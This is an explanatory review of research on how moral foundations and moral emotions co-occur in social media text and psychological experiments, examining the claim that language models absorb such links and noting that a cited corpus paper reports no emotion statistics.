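# Emotions and Moral Foundations in Social Media, and Whether Language Models Learn the Links Between Them

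## Moral foundations, moral emotions and the claim about language models

Social media posts about right and wrong are often emotional. Someone who accuses a company of cheating its customers may sound angry, and someone who describes a neglected child may express compassion. Psychologists have long asked whether particular emotions go with particular kinds of moral concern. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, now ask the same question about large collections of text. The question also applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote. If anger and accusations of cheating tend to appear together in that text, a model could learn to associate them.

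The research uses one vocabulary for moral concerns and another for emotions. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt had a large part in both.

### The five foundations

In 2004, Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed Moral Foundations Theory, the view that human morality draws on several separate kinds of concern. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of morality, had argued that there was only one, justice, and that children everywhere grow towards a fuller understanding of it. Haidt and Joseph searched work in anthropology and evolutionary biology for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and already had an evolutionary explanation. They compared moral codes to cuisines, which differ enormously but all have to please a tongue with the same few taste receptors.

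*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) traces each foundation to a problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. Care, for instance, goes back to the long dependence of human children. Its original trigger was the distress of one's own child, and its present triggers include baby seals and cartoon characters. The paper uses "innate" to mean only "organized in advance of experience". Culture revises this initial organization, so societies differ in how much they build on each foundation. The theory is a descriptive account of what people moralize and does not address whether they are right to.

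Each foundation has a virtue at one pole and a vice at the other. Graham and colleagues also list characteristic emotions for each.

| Foundation | Virtue | Vice | Characteristic emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Care | Harm | Compassion for the victim, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Fairness | Cheating | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Loyalty | Betrayal | Group pride, rage at traitors |
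| Authority | Authority | Subversion | Respect, fear |
| Purity (or sanctity) | Purity | Degradation | Disgust |

The theorists expected links between emotions and foundations from the start, but not a one-to-one match. Anger, counting rage as a form of it, appears beside three of the five foundations, so a finding that angry posts often concern cheating would fit the theory no better than a finding that they often concern harm. Disgust appears beside only purity, but that link holds partly by definition, since the theorists describe purity as having grown out of disgust and the avoidance of disease.

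Researchers often merge the two poles of a moral foundation, such as care and harm. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues had annotators label the poles separately, because a tweet condemning harm need not express care. They contrast "We must end suffering" with "We must provide kindness and compassion." The distinction probably matters even more when emotions are also studied, since gratitude is likely to accompany fairness and anger to accompany cheating, and a single label for both poles would hide that difference.

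The foundations also fall into two groups. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups and institutions together. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives higher on the binding ones. How often each concern appears in a set of posts therefore depends partly on who wrote them.

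The list of foundations has changed since 2013. Critics objected that the theory neglected equality, and other researchers found that people's beliefs about equal shares were separable from their beliefs about deserved shares. In response, Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). Equality covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, while proportionality covers intuitions that people should get rewards in line with their merit or contribution. The two are separate dimensions, so a person can care about both. Atari and colleagues built a new questionnaire around the resulting six foundations, using data from 25 populations, partly because answers to the old one were hard to compare across countries.

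The split matters for studies of text. A complaint about a pay gap between men and women and a complaint about a colleague who takes credit for other people's work both count as cheating under the older scheme, but they may not come with the same emotion. Atari and colleagues deliberately included many statements about emotional reactions in the pool of candidate items for the new questionnaire, because they regard moral judgment as fast and intuitive. To the extent that such items remain in the final version, a correlation between people's foundation scores and their emotions is partly built in.

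### Moral sentiment and moral emotion

In work on text, "moral sentiment" means the moral concern that a text expresses, not a feeling, and annotators record it by foundation. Hoover and colleagues define the annotator's task as deciding which categories of moral values, if any, are relevant to a document, and they contrast it with labelling positive and negative tone or basic emotions. The label applies only to the text, since people can signal values they do not hold, and the annotators' guide discourages guesses about what a writer privately meant.

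Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, defines moral emotions, by contrast, as emotions linked to the welfare of society as a whole, or at least of people other than the one who judges or acts.

An invented post shows the difference:

> Our landlord kept the whole deposit and made up the damage to justify it. Disgusting. I'm furious.

The post's moral sentiment is cheating, because the landlord was dishonest and took money he had no right to. The stated emotion is anger. If the last two sentences were removed, the post would still accuse the landlord of cheating but would name no emotion. If they were replaced with "I feel so sorry for whoever rents it next", the moral sentiment would still include cheating, but the emotion would be compassion.

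The word "disgusting" might well lead an annotator of emotions to record disgust. It is also one of the anchor words that Hoover and colleagues gave their annotators for the vice of degradation, so a literal-minded moral annotator might add that label to a post about a rental deposit. "Compassion" could likewise prompt both an emotion label and a moral one, because it is an anchor word for care. Some of the overlap between the two kinds of label therefore comes from shared vocabulary, and it would appear even if the writer had no concern with purity.

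### Haidt's four families

According to Haidt, an emotion is moral to the degree that it arises easily over events in which the person has no stake, such as reading about an injustice to strangers, and inclines people to act in ways that help others or uphold the social order. Anger at racism directed at other people is a clear moral emotion, while rage at a personal frustration may not be one. Fear is a marginal case because it mostly concerns the self and close kin.

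Haidt sorts the main moral emotions into families, one of which, the other-condemning family, contains contempt, anger and disgust. People feel anger at unjustified treatment and want to strike back. In a study with John Sabini, Haidt showed people film clips of injustice and asked them to rate possible endings. Viewers disliked endings in which the victim forgave and grew, and preferred those in which the perpetrator suffered and knew why. On Haidt's account, disgust began as a guard against bad food and spread to violations of rules about the body, then in many cultures to hypocrisy, betrayal and cruelty. It makes people want to avoid or expel the offender. Contempt is a cooler emotion that involves looking down on someone and leads to less warmth and respect toward them later.

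The self-conscious family (shame, embarrassment and guilt) concerns one's own conduct. Guilt moves people to apologize and make amends, while shame makes them want to hide. Compassion is the only full member of the other-suffering family. The other-praising family consists of gratitude and elevation. Elevation is Haidt's name for the warm feeling and the wish to become better that people report when they hear of a stranger's kindness.

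These families differ in whose conduct or fortune the emotion is about, while the foundations differ in the kind of concern at issue, so neither classification determines the other. When the landlord cheats the tenant, the tenant feels anger, a friend of the tenant may feel compassion, and the landlord may feel guilt. The emotion in a post therefore depends on the writer's role in the events as well as on the type of wrong. Posts involving the same foundation could express quite different emotions in a forum where people confess than in one where they complain.

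The schemes also differ somewhat in content. Graham and colleagues associate authority with respect and fear, neither of which belongs to Haidt's four families. Researchers who looked only for Haidt's principal moral emotions could easily conclude that authority has no distinctive emotion. Haidt called his ranking of the emotions on the two marks "highly speculative", a Western researcher's best guess about his own culture.

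### How to measure co-occurrence

Here, two labels co-occur when they appear on the same text more often than they would by chance, given their separate frequencies. Suppose annotators read 1,000 posts and find anger in 200, cheating in 150, and both in 75.

| | Cheating | No cheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anger** | 75 | 125 | 200 |
| **No anger** | 75 | 725 | 800 |
| **Total** | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

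The totals at the edges are the marginal distribution: how common each label is. The four inner cells are the joint distribution: how the labels combine. If anger and cheating had nothing to do with each other, 15 per cent of the 200 angry posts would concern cheating, which is 30 posts. The actual number is 75. The chance of cheating given anger is 75/200, or 0.375, against a base rate of 0.15. The ratio of the two is the lift:

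lift = 0.375 / 0.15 = 2.5

A lift of 1 means no association. The lift is the same in the other direction. Half of the cheating posts are angry, compared with a fifth of all posts, which gives the same lift of 2.5.

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation for two yes-or-no labels. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no association:

phi = (75 × 725 − 125 × 75) / √(200 × 800 × 150 × 850) ≈ 0.32

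Phi can reach 1 only when both labels are equally common. With these totals its maximum is about 0.84, which it would reach if every cheating post were angry. An association of 0.32 is substantial for social data, but 125 of the 200 angry posts are not about cheating, and half the cheating posts contain no anger. The association therefore describes rates across posts and is a poor guide to any single post.

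Lift can mislead when a label is rare, so readers also need the counts. Hoover and colleagues report that every category of moral sentiment is rare. If 100 of 1,000 posts are labeled with disgust, 20 with degradation, and 5 with both, independence would predict 2 posts with both labels. The lift is again 2.5, but phi is only 0.07 and the result depends on just 5 posts.

The mix of topics can also produce an association. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 posts in the first example are about a banking scandal, and 150 of these are angry and 120 concern cheating. Among the other 700 posts, 50 are angry and 30 concern cheating, so the overall totals are the same as before. Even if anger and cheating are unrelated within each group, about 62 posts will have both labels, 60 of them about the scandal, and the lift across the whole set will be about 2.1. That lift is an artefact for a psychologist who wants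 to know whether cheating provokes anger more than other wrongs do. It is less clear-cut for someone asking what a language model could learn, because the pairing is present in the pooled text, although a model that keeps track of the topic would gain little from it.

### The claim about models

Saim and Jiang (April 2026) make the claim in their review of related work in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, as background to an experiment in which they added emotions to moral situations. They report that Hoover and colleagues annotated moral sentiment in social media and found systematic co-occurrence "between specific emotions and moral foundations in naturalistic text". They write that this finding suggests language models "trained on such data may absorb these associations".

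In their introduction, they give a second version of the claim. They reason that people's moral judgments are full of emotion and that online discussion and news reflect those judgments, so models may encode associations between emotional cues and moral *evaluations*. An evaluation is a verdict on how acceptable an act is, and a model could learn that remorse makes such verdicts more lenient without connecting remorse to any particular foundation. Evidence for this version therefore does not automatically support the version about foundations.

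The sentence about foundations, hedged as it is with "may", compresses three claims.

1. The links exist in the text: particular emotions and particular foundations co-occur in what people post.
2. Training can transmit them: a model that learns to predict such text picks up the pairings along with the grammar and the facts.
3. Models show them: the pairings turn up in what models write, in how they judge, or in their internal workings.

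To show that the links exist in the text, researchers have to label the same posts for both emotions and foundations and publish the joint counts. Foundation labels alone give only half of the table above. Evidence about whether models learn the links from the text has to come from training itself. The cleanest test would train two models on text that differs only in how often, for example, disgust appears beside degradation, and then compare them. Finding the pairing both in tweets and in a finished model is much weaker evidence, because the model's training text also includes novels, news and very possibly Haidt's own papers, and developers usually train it further on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers.

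Researchers can test whether a finished model shows the links between emotions and moral foundations without knowing where those links came from. They would need to measure emotions and foundations together in the model's output or internal activations, then compare the result with human writing on the same topics. A model could match people closely for reasons unrelated to social media. It could also have learned the links but seldom display them, if later training taught it to answer moral questions in an even tone.

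## Psychological experiments on whether each kind of wrong has its own emotion

Psychologists usually test the links between emotions and kinds of wrong by giving people short descriptions of misconduct and asking what they feel. Unlike researchers who collect social media posts, they can present harm, cheating and degradation to the same people under the same conditions. But the results depend on a few invented examples, and psychologists disagree about whether those examples are fair.

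### Contempt, anger and disgust

In *The CAD Triad Hypothesis*, Rozin, Lowery and colleagues (1999), including Haidt, proposed that contempt, anger and disgust each respond to violations of a different moral code. They took the three codes from the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who had found them in Hindu Indians' explanations of why acts were wrong. Autonomy covers harm and violations of individual rights, community covers duty, loyalty and respect for hierarchy, and divinity covers sin, impurity and the degradation of the soul. The hypothesis pairs contempt with community, anger with autonomy and disgust with divinity, and is named after the initials each pair shares. Rozin and colleagues expected many individual exceptions, but predicted a substantial relationship on average across many violations.

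In the main experiment, students in Philadelphia and Hiroshima read 46 situations, each told from the point of view of someone involved in an event or watching it. One group (90 Americans and 103 Japanese) matched each situation to a face from a sheet of six photographs, two for each emotion. Another group (20 Americans and 171 Japanese) matched it to one of the three emotion words or their Japanese translations. Both groups could also answer that nothing fitted. The analysis covers 27 of the situations: 12 violations of community, such as a child swearing at their parents; 10 of autonomy, such as a thief taking a blind person's purse; and 5 of divinity, such as someone touching a corpse. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the prediction.

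| Type of wrong | Predicted emotion | US, faces | Japan, faces | US, words | Japan, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Contempt | 66 | 53 | 28 | 26 |
| Autonomy | Anger | 57 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Divinity | Disgust | 71 | 53 | 79 | 46 |

The predicted emotion was the most common choice in all 12 cells. On average, participants chose it 52 per cent of the time, against the 29 per cent that Rozin and colleagues expected by chance. The result for contempt depends heavily on the photographs. When participants were asked to choose a word for a community violation, they said in almost half of cases that none of the three words fitted. Social media posts are mostly words, so the link between contempt and community violations may be hard to find there.

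Rozin and colleagues also gave Shweder's definitions to other students (36 American and 100 Japanese) and asked them to classify the situations. On average, only 43 per cent of the Americans and 40 per cent of the Japanese chose the most popular code for a situation. The Americans' most popular choice matched the researchers' classification for 18 of the 27 situations. Still, when more students assigned a situation to a code, participants in the main experiment tended to report more of the emotion predicted for that code. All 24 correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.49. But these correlations compare the averages of different groups of people. No participant both classified an act and reported an emotion about it, which would have been closer to finding two labels on the same post.

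Some of the divinity examples hardly involved morality. Every American in the word task chose disgust for eating rotten meat, but only 11 per cent of the Americans who classified the act called it a violation of divinity.

### From three codes to five foundations

Moral Foundations Theory divided Shweder's three codes into five foundations. According to *Testing moral foundation theory* (Landmann and Hess, 2017), Haidt and Graham traced autonomy to care and fairness, community to loyalty and authority, and divinity to purity. The list of characteristic emotions grew with the list of foundations, and Haidt and Joseph at first paired violations of authority with resentment. Contempt, one of the three emotions in the original CAD hypothesis, no longer had its own foundation. The CAD experiments cannot support this longer list, because participants could not choose compassion or resentment and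 the community examples mixed loyalty with authority.

Engineers have nevertheless built similar lists into software. Kadastik, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Values in Museum Artifacts in the SPICE project*, describe a tool that recommends museum objects according to the values and emotions associated with them. SPICE was a European project to involve more people in museums. The tool relies on a table of correspondences that includes these rows:

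| Emotion | Foundation and pole |
|---|---|
| Anger | Cheating (fairness) |
| Disgust | Degradation (purity) |
| Compassion | Harm (care) |
| Fear | Subversion (authority) |
| Contempt | Betrayal (loyalty) and cheating (fairness) |

Kadastik and colleagues took the pairs of values and emotions from Haidt's theory and translated the emotions into psychologist Robert Plutchik's scheme, which they call a "manual mapping". They did not measure anyone's reactions. The tool combines typical words for a value and typical words for an emotion into one concept, such as "degradation-disgust", and assigns an object to that concept when enough of those words appear in the object's description. In a trial with 12 objects from the Hecht Museum in Haifa, the tool classified a catapult as degradation-disgust because its Wikipedia page contained the words "weapons" and "molestation".

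This may be good enough for suggesting what a visitor should look at next. But the engineers built the link between disgust and degradation into the tool, so anyone who counted how often the two coincide in its output would only be finding that link again. The original triad is also still used. *Why do Public Debates Escalate?*, a 2026 political science paper, presents it as an explicit mapping from moral codes to emotions.

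### The constructionist objection

Constructionists deny that there are separate mental mechanisms for anger, disgust, harm and purity. In their view, people form an emotion by interpreting a general feeling, which varies in pleasantness and arousal, using what they know about the situation. An unpleasant, aroused feeling becomes anger when someone has an offence in mind and disgust when they have contamination in mind. *How to think about emotion and morality* represents this view as a Venn diagram, whose overlapping circles are general processes that combine to produce both disgust and judgments of impurity. The alternative would be drawn as arrows, one from a "disgust circuit" to disgust and another from a "purity foundation" to judgments of impurity.

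Constructionists hold that a specific link between disgust and purity would require disgust to accompany only purity violations, and purity violations to bring only disgust. They argue that a matching task cannot show this, because a participant who feels both angry and disgusted has to pick one. The instructions in the CAD experiments let people list several answers in order of fit, but the percentages for each type of wrong add up to about 100 or less, so the analysis seems to have used only first choices.

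Defenders reply that the theory does not predict exclusive pairs of emotions and foundations. Landmann and Hess take it to predict only that a characteristic emotion will be stronger for violations of its own foundation than for other violations. Constructionists think this weakens the theory too much, since heavy overlap is hard to reconcile with separate mechanisms. The weaker claim is still enough for research on text, because co-occurrence is a matter of relative frequency, whatever mechanism produces it.

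Landmann and Hess tested the weaker claim on 195 visitors, aged 16 to 76, at an open day at the Humboldt University in Berlin. The visitors read scenes that each violated one foundation, such as a boy placing a thumbtack on another student's chair (care) or a man leaving the family business to work for its main competitor (loyalty). After each scene they rated seven emotions from 1 (not at all) to 6 (extremely), so they could report as many as they felt. These were the mean ratings:

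| Emotion | Care | Fairness | Authority | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.70 | 3.78 | 3.59 | 3.03 | 1.87 |
| Rage | 3.01 | 2.95 | 2.54 | 2.46 | 1.63 |
| Compassion | 3.02 | 1.46 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| Disgust | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 3.07 |
| Contempt | 3.25 | 3.30 | 2.26 | 2.71 | 2.67 |
| Resentment | 3.91 | 3.58 | 3.01 | 3.17 | 3.28 |
| Fear | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.07 | 1.24 | 1.33 |

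Disgust fits the theory well. It was 1.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d) higher for purity violations than for loyalty violations, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. Compassion was much higher for care than for fairness (d = 1.36), but it was nearly as high for purity as for care. Anger was about as high for care (d = 0.06) and authority (d = 0.15) as for fairness, and was low only for purity. Contempt and resentment were both lowest on average for authority, although the CAD hypothesis links contempt to community, which includes authority, and Haidt and Joseph had linked resentment to authority itself.

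Visitors rated purity violations slightly higher on resentment (in German, *Abneigung*, which is closer to "aversion") than on disgust. Knowing only that a visitor felt strong disgust, one could guess the foundation fairly well, but it would be harder to guess the emotion knowing only that the scene concerned purity.

The results also fit poorly with a simple version of constructionism. Landmann and Hess included fear, which is unpleasant and arousing, to check for general bad feeling, but it stayed low throughout. Cheating and betrayal drew little compassion, though they should have drawn plenty if every vice were a form of harm, as some constructionists hold. Landmann and Hess suggest that three kinds of concern have emotional roots: other people's suffering, which brings compassion; intentional norm violations, which bring anger; and impurity, which brings disgust. About half of the visitors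 intended to vote for the Greens or the Left Party, so the pattern may not hold among strong conservatives.

Everyday events seem to produce less distinct emotions than written scenes. Landmann and Hess cite a reanalysis of a diary study in which people reported recent moral events from their own lives. In the reanalysis, unfairness did not provoke significantly stronger anger than other violations, and purity violations provoked no more disgust than harmful acts.

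### The dispute over disgust and purity

The link between disgust and purity has the most support in these experiments, and critics have focused on it. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, reviewed 158 papers that defined moral purity and found about nine understandings of it, ranging from respecting God to not eating revolting things. Researchers have used incest, selling one's soul, keeping an untidy home and deliberately wearing mismatched clothes as examples of impurity. Gray and colleagues argue that the main thing these acts share is that they do not obviously harm another person, and conclude that purity is too incoherent to have a special tie to disgust. They also report correlations above 0.86 between people's ratings of impurity and of harm, so participants may not see the acts as victimless.

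Gray is a party to the dispute, having helped develop the rival theory that moral judgment rests on perceived harm. The variety of definitions is still a difficulty, including for anyone who has to decide which posts express degradation.

*On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* (Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues, 2015) examined whether disgust responds to immorality in general. Each of 400 people recruited online read one of 40 scenes, about half of which described good acts, then rated five emotions and judged how morally good or bad the act was. Judgments of immorality correlated with anger at 0.53 and with disgust at 0.46. Partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that a third measure can account for, were 0.36 for anger with disgust controlled and 0.22 for disgust with anger controlled. Anger alone accounted for 29 per cent of the variation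 in moral judgments, and disgust added another 3 percentage points.

Kayyal and colleagues acknowledge that anger and disgust overlap so much that general negative feeling might explain these results. Either way, the finding is much stronger evidence against disgust as a general moral emotion than against its link with purity. If disgust is specific to purity violations, it should poorly predict how people judge theft.

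Their second study bears more directly on purity. They wrote 22 moral and immoral scenes, some of which included a possible source of infection, such as blood, saliva or sex. Ninety students chose one word for their reaction to each scene and rated its intensity from 1 to 7. Disgust was scored as 0 when they chose another word. Mean disgust was 1.9 for scenes with a source of infection and 0.2 for the others. Across the scenes, disgust and immorality were almost unrelated (r = 0.08). Royzman and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *CAD or MAD?* (2014). They used violations of divinity that involved no pathogens and found mainly anger and little evidence of disgust.

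Physical revulsion does not account for everything people report, however. Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, asked 20 students to rate several sets of scenes. One set combined a wrong with something revolting, such as someone deliberately dropping a cockroach on a person's plate. A matched set kept the revolting thing but removed the wrong, so the cockroach ran across the plate by itself. Another set described injustices with nothing revolting in them, such as a waiter who avoids serving Indian customers. The students reported more disgust at the revolting wrongs than at the injustices, as the specific view predicts. They were also more disgusted by the revolting wrongs than by the matched scenes, so the wrongdoing seems to have added to their disgust. But the revolting wrongs made them just as angry as the injustices did.

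Oaten and colleagues then scanned the brains of 22 people as they read the scenes. After subtracting the response to the matched scenes, they found activity that looked more like anger than disgust. Both samples were small, and inferring an emotion from brain activity is uncertain. Still, the students may have called themselves disgusted partly because they were angry.

Differences between people offer some further support for a specific link between disgust and purity. *Disgust Sensitivity Is Primarily Associated With Purity-Based Moral Judgments* (Brandt, Wagemans and Zeelenberg, 2018) found that how easily a person feels disgust is related mainly to their judgments about purity.

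Both sides point out that people use the word "disgust" loosely. Kayyal and colleagues suggest that people say "that's disgusting" about a wrong much as they might say "that stinks", so the apparent link between disgust and immorality may partly be a figure of speech. Supporters of the CAD hypothesis use the same observation to defend the link between disgust and purity. According to *Different influences of moral violation with and without physical impurity*, they hold that people who say they are disgusted by harm or unfairness are confusing disgust with another emotion, such as anger. Other psychologists think these people really are disgusted, and that they are reacting to the wrongdoer's bad character, whichever norm was broken.

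The German visitors gave cheating a disgust rating of only 1.48, which might mean that the German word *Ekel* is closer to physical revulsion than the English "disgust" is. But Rozin and colleagues list German among the languages in which people use the word for disgust in a moral sense, so the difference may come from the examples.

### Severity, oddness and arousal

Examples of different kinds of wrong also differ in seriousness, which affects emotion. Rozin and colleagues asked 21 American students to rate how bad each CAD situation would make the person in it feel, from 0 to 4. Violations of autonomy averaged 2.6 and violations of community 1.5. The worse the situation, the less often other students had matched it to a contempt face (r = −0.73) and the more often to an anger face (r = 0.43). Contempt might therefore have seemed specific to violations of community only because those examples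 were milder.

To check whether severity explained the pattern, Rozin and colleagues compared the four worst violations of community with four milder violations of autonomy. Americans still chose contempt faces over anger faces for community, by 56 to 34 per cent, and anger over contempt for autonomy, by 53 to 39 per cent. This suggests that severity does not fully explain the pattern, although the comparison covers only eight situations. Severity can also hide a link. Burning the national flag is a serious violation of community, and most people matched it to anger.

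Landmann and Hess found that purity scenes evoked less anger but more disgust than the other scenes. Severity alone cannot explain this, because if the purity scenes had just been milder, all the emotions should have been weaker.

Oddness is harder to rule out. Gray and colleagues point out that purity examples are often bizarre, and people may feel disgust at strange acts whether or not they regard them as impure. If so, comparing strange purity violations with ordinary harms would produce a link between purity and disgust that might disappear if the harms were equally strange. Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013), in *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, asked 331 people to rate how unnatural, disgusting, damaging and angering various acts were. Ratings of unnaturalness and disgust correlated at 0.73, and the researchers averaged them into a measure of impurity, so an act that was merely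 weird could score highly on it.

Chakroff and colleagues also combined damage and anger into a measure of harmfulness, which correlated with impurity at 0.76. People rated acts directed at oneself as more impure than harmful (4.4 against 3.9 out of 7), while acts directed at others scored about the same on both. After the researchers removed the overlap between the two measures, harming oneself counted as more impure than defiling someone else. Many standard purity examples are private acts and most harm examples have a victim, so part of the apparent difference between foundations may be a difference between targets. Constructionists also object to removing this kind of overlap, because disgust without everything it shares with anger may no longer be an emotion that anyone feels.

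Arousal mainly complicates experiments that run in the other direction, from emotion to judgment. Experimenters have exposed people to a foul smell or a revolting film, then compared their moral judgments with those of people who felt neutral or sad. The comparison groups were also less aroused, so arousal rather than disgust could explain the harsher judgments. When psychologists induced disgust, anger, fear and sadness in the same experiment, all four made people condemn unfair and impure acts more severely, to about the same extent, and self-reported arousal accounted for the effect. High arousal could also hide a real link between a kind of wrong and a particular emotion if it led upset participants to give every negative emotion a high rating.

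### What each side predicts for social media

Both sides expect angry posts to contain more accusations than calm ones, so a lift above 1 between anger and cheating does not show which side is right. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 posts express some vice, and that anger appears in 40 per cent of those posts, whichever vice they concern, and in 5 per cent of the other 600. Anger then appears in 190 posts, or 19 per cent of the total, so the lift between anger and cheating is 0.40/0.19, or about 2.1. The lift between anger and every other vice would be the same. Within the 400 posts that express a vice, each lift would be 1.

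A fair test therefore has to compare the vices. If the specific view is right, disgust should appear more often with degradation than with other vices, compassion more often with harm, and anger more often with cheating. If the general view is right, anger, disgust and contempt should be spread across all the vices, and any differences should shrink once researchers account for severity and topic. Party loyalty could also make the pattern harder to detect, since American voters report less anger, contempt and disgust at a politician's wrongdoing when the politician belongs to their own party.

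The experiments make a mixed result more likely than either extreme. Harjani, He and Chao (2023), in *The Moral Foundations of Vaccine Passports*, summarize earlier research similarly: purity violations bring disgust, results for harm and fairness are mixed, and violations in general often trigger a blend of negative emotions called "moral outrage". Based on the evidence from Berlin, anger should be common alongside every vice except degradation, disgust should be concentrated alongside degradation, and compassion should appear alongside both harm and degradation.

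Disgust will be the hardest of these to test in English, because a post that calls a tax cheat "disgusting" may not show whether the writer felt disgust or meant anger. Disgust would support the general view, and anger would support the specific view.

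## What human annotators have labelled in tweets and comments

Testing these predictions directly requires posts that people have labelled for both emotions and foundations. Saim and Jiang credit Hoover and colleagues with evidence of this kind. But the corpus Hoover and colleagues introduced, the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, has no emotion labels, and their paper reports no statistics on emotions and foundations together. The corpus is still relevant because its moral labels capture some emotion.

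### Building the Twitter corpus

Hoover and colleagues collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics they expected to be morally charged. These were Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over Freddie Gray's death in police custody, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and a set of tweets from earlier research on hate speech. They wanted a wide range of moral concerns, so they included topics associated with the left, the right, both sides and neither.

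Even on these topics, moral language was too rare for purely random sampling. Hoover and colleagues therefore scored each tweet by how close its words were in meaning to short lists of seed words, one list for each of the ten virtues and vices. For every topic, they took the 500 highest-scoring tweets in each category and added 500 with scores near zero. Some tweets scored highly in several categories, so removing duplicates left fewer than 5,500 tweets per topic.

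The annotators were 13 undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California, who trained together in repeated sessions. Ten described themselves as at least slightly liberal, one as moderate, and two as at least slightly conservative. On a questionnaire about their own values, scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care, 3.55 for fairness, and 1.46 for purity.

At least three annotators read each tweet independently. They could apply any combination of the ten moral labels or mark the tweet "nonmoral". A label counted if at least half of a tweet's annotators chose it. That meant two votes out of three, or two out of four, which is a tie. Many of the election and #MeToo tweets had an even number of annotators. On those tweets, ties produced 61 per cent of the moral labels for the election and 63 per cent for #MeToo.

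Later papers describe the corpus differently. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, count 23 annotators. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) describes a version with 21 annotators and 33,687 different tweets. Two studies of "the Twitter corpus" may not use exactly the same data.

### How far the annotators agreed

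Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa can be low for a rare label even if annotators give the same answer on nearly every tweet. Suppose two people read 100 tweets, each finds degradation in 5, and only 2 of these are the same tweets. They agree on 94 tweets overall, because neither finds degradation in 92. Chance would produce agreement on about 90.5, so:

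kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Hoover and colleagues also report an agreement score adjusted for how common each label is. In this example it would be much higher, at 0.88, but most of that agreement is on tweets that neither annotator labelled as degradation. Someone studying the emotions that accompany degradation needs the tweets with that label, and the two annotators would have applied it to mostly different tweets.

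The table gives the unadjusted kappas for each topic, with the share of tweets that the majority considered nonmoral.

| Topic | Nonmoral (%) | All labels | Harm | Cheating | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 39 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Baltimore protests | 69 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Black Lives Matter | 30 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 2016 election | 47 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
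| Hate speech | 90 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 19 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| #MeToo | 33 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The paper also gives figures for the whole corpus, but they are identical to those for Hurricane Sandy, so at least one of the two columns is presumably wrong.

On every topic, annotators agreed less about degradation than about harm or cheating. This is unfortunate because the link between disgust and purity has the most experimental support. Across the whole corpus, Ren and colleagues also found noticeably lower agreement on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness.

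Some of the disagreement comes from stable personal habits. Ren and colleagues trained a model to predict individual annotators' labels, and its accuracy score for purity rose from 56 to 73 out of 100 when they let it adjust to each annotator. They also found groups of annotators who had never labelled the same tweets, so a difference between two topics might partly be a difference between the people who labelled them.

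Random disagreement among annotators would make a real link between an emotion and a foundation look weaker, but a habit they share could produce a false one. For instance, if annotators treat the word "disgusting" as a sign of degradation, the labels for disgust and degradation will occur together whatever the tweets are about.

### What co-occurs in the paper

Hoover and colleagues use "co-occur" only for moral categories, first to explain why moral sentiment is difficult to measure and again to explain why their sampling produced duplicates. They do not report how often any two categories appear together. They mention emotions mainly as a contrast, since they think annotators need more training to label moral sentiment than to label valence or basic emotions.

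Saim and Jiang therefore credit the paper with a result it does not contain. They may have mistaken a remark about overlapping moral categories for one about emotions, though this is only a guess. The error removes the evidence they cite for the first step of the argument, that particular emotions and particular foundations go together in what people post. Such links may still exist in tweets, and the results of Saim and Jiang's own experiment do not depend on the citation.

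### Emotion words in the moral labels

The anchor words in the coding guide for the Twitter corpus build some emotion into the moral labels. Those for degradation are "disgusting", "dirty", "repulsive" and "revolting", at least three of which describe something that causes disgust. Those for care include "compassion". None of the anchor words names anger. Those for cheating, for example, are "unfair", "unequal", "unjust" and "dishonest".

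If researchers added emotion labels to these tweets, they would probably find that disgust occurs with degradation and compassion with care, partly because the guide links these pairs. A link between anger and cheating would be more informative. The guide associates compassion with the virtue of care, although Moral Foundations Theory treats it as a response to victims of harm. A tweet that pities a victim might reasonably be labelled care, harm, or both.

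Annotators were supposed to consider context as well as vocabulary. Under the guide, for example, someone who threatens to "murder" a dog for being too cute is not expressing harm. But in a later version of the guide, an emotion word can determine the label. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, use tweets from the earlier corpus as examples for their annotators. In one, the writer calls it "absolutely disgusting" that retailers exploit a storm to sell their goods. Trager and colleagues label this as purity, explaining that the writer expresses disgust, though many readers would probably call the profiteering unfair.

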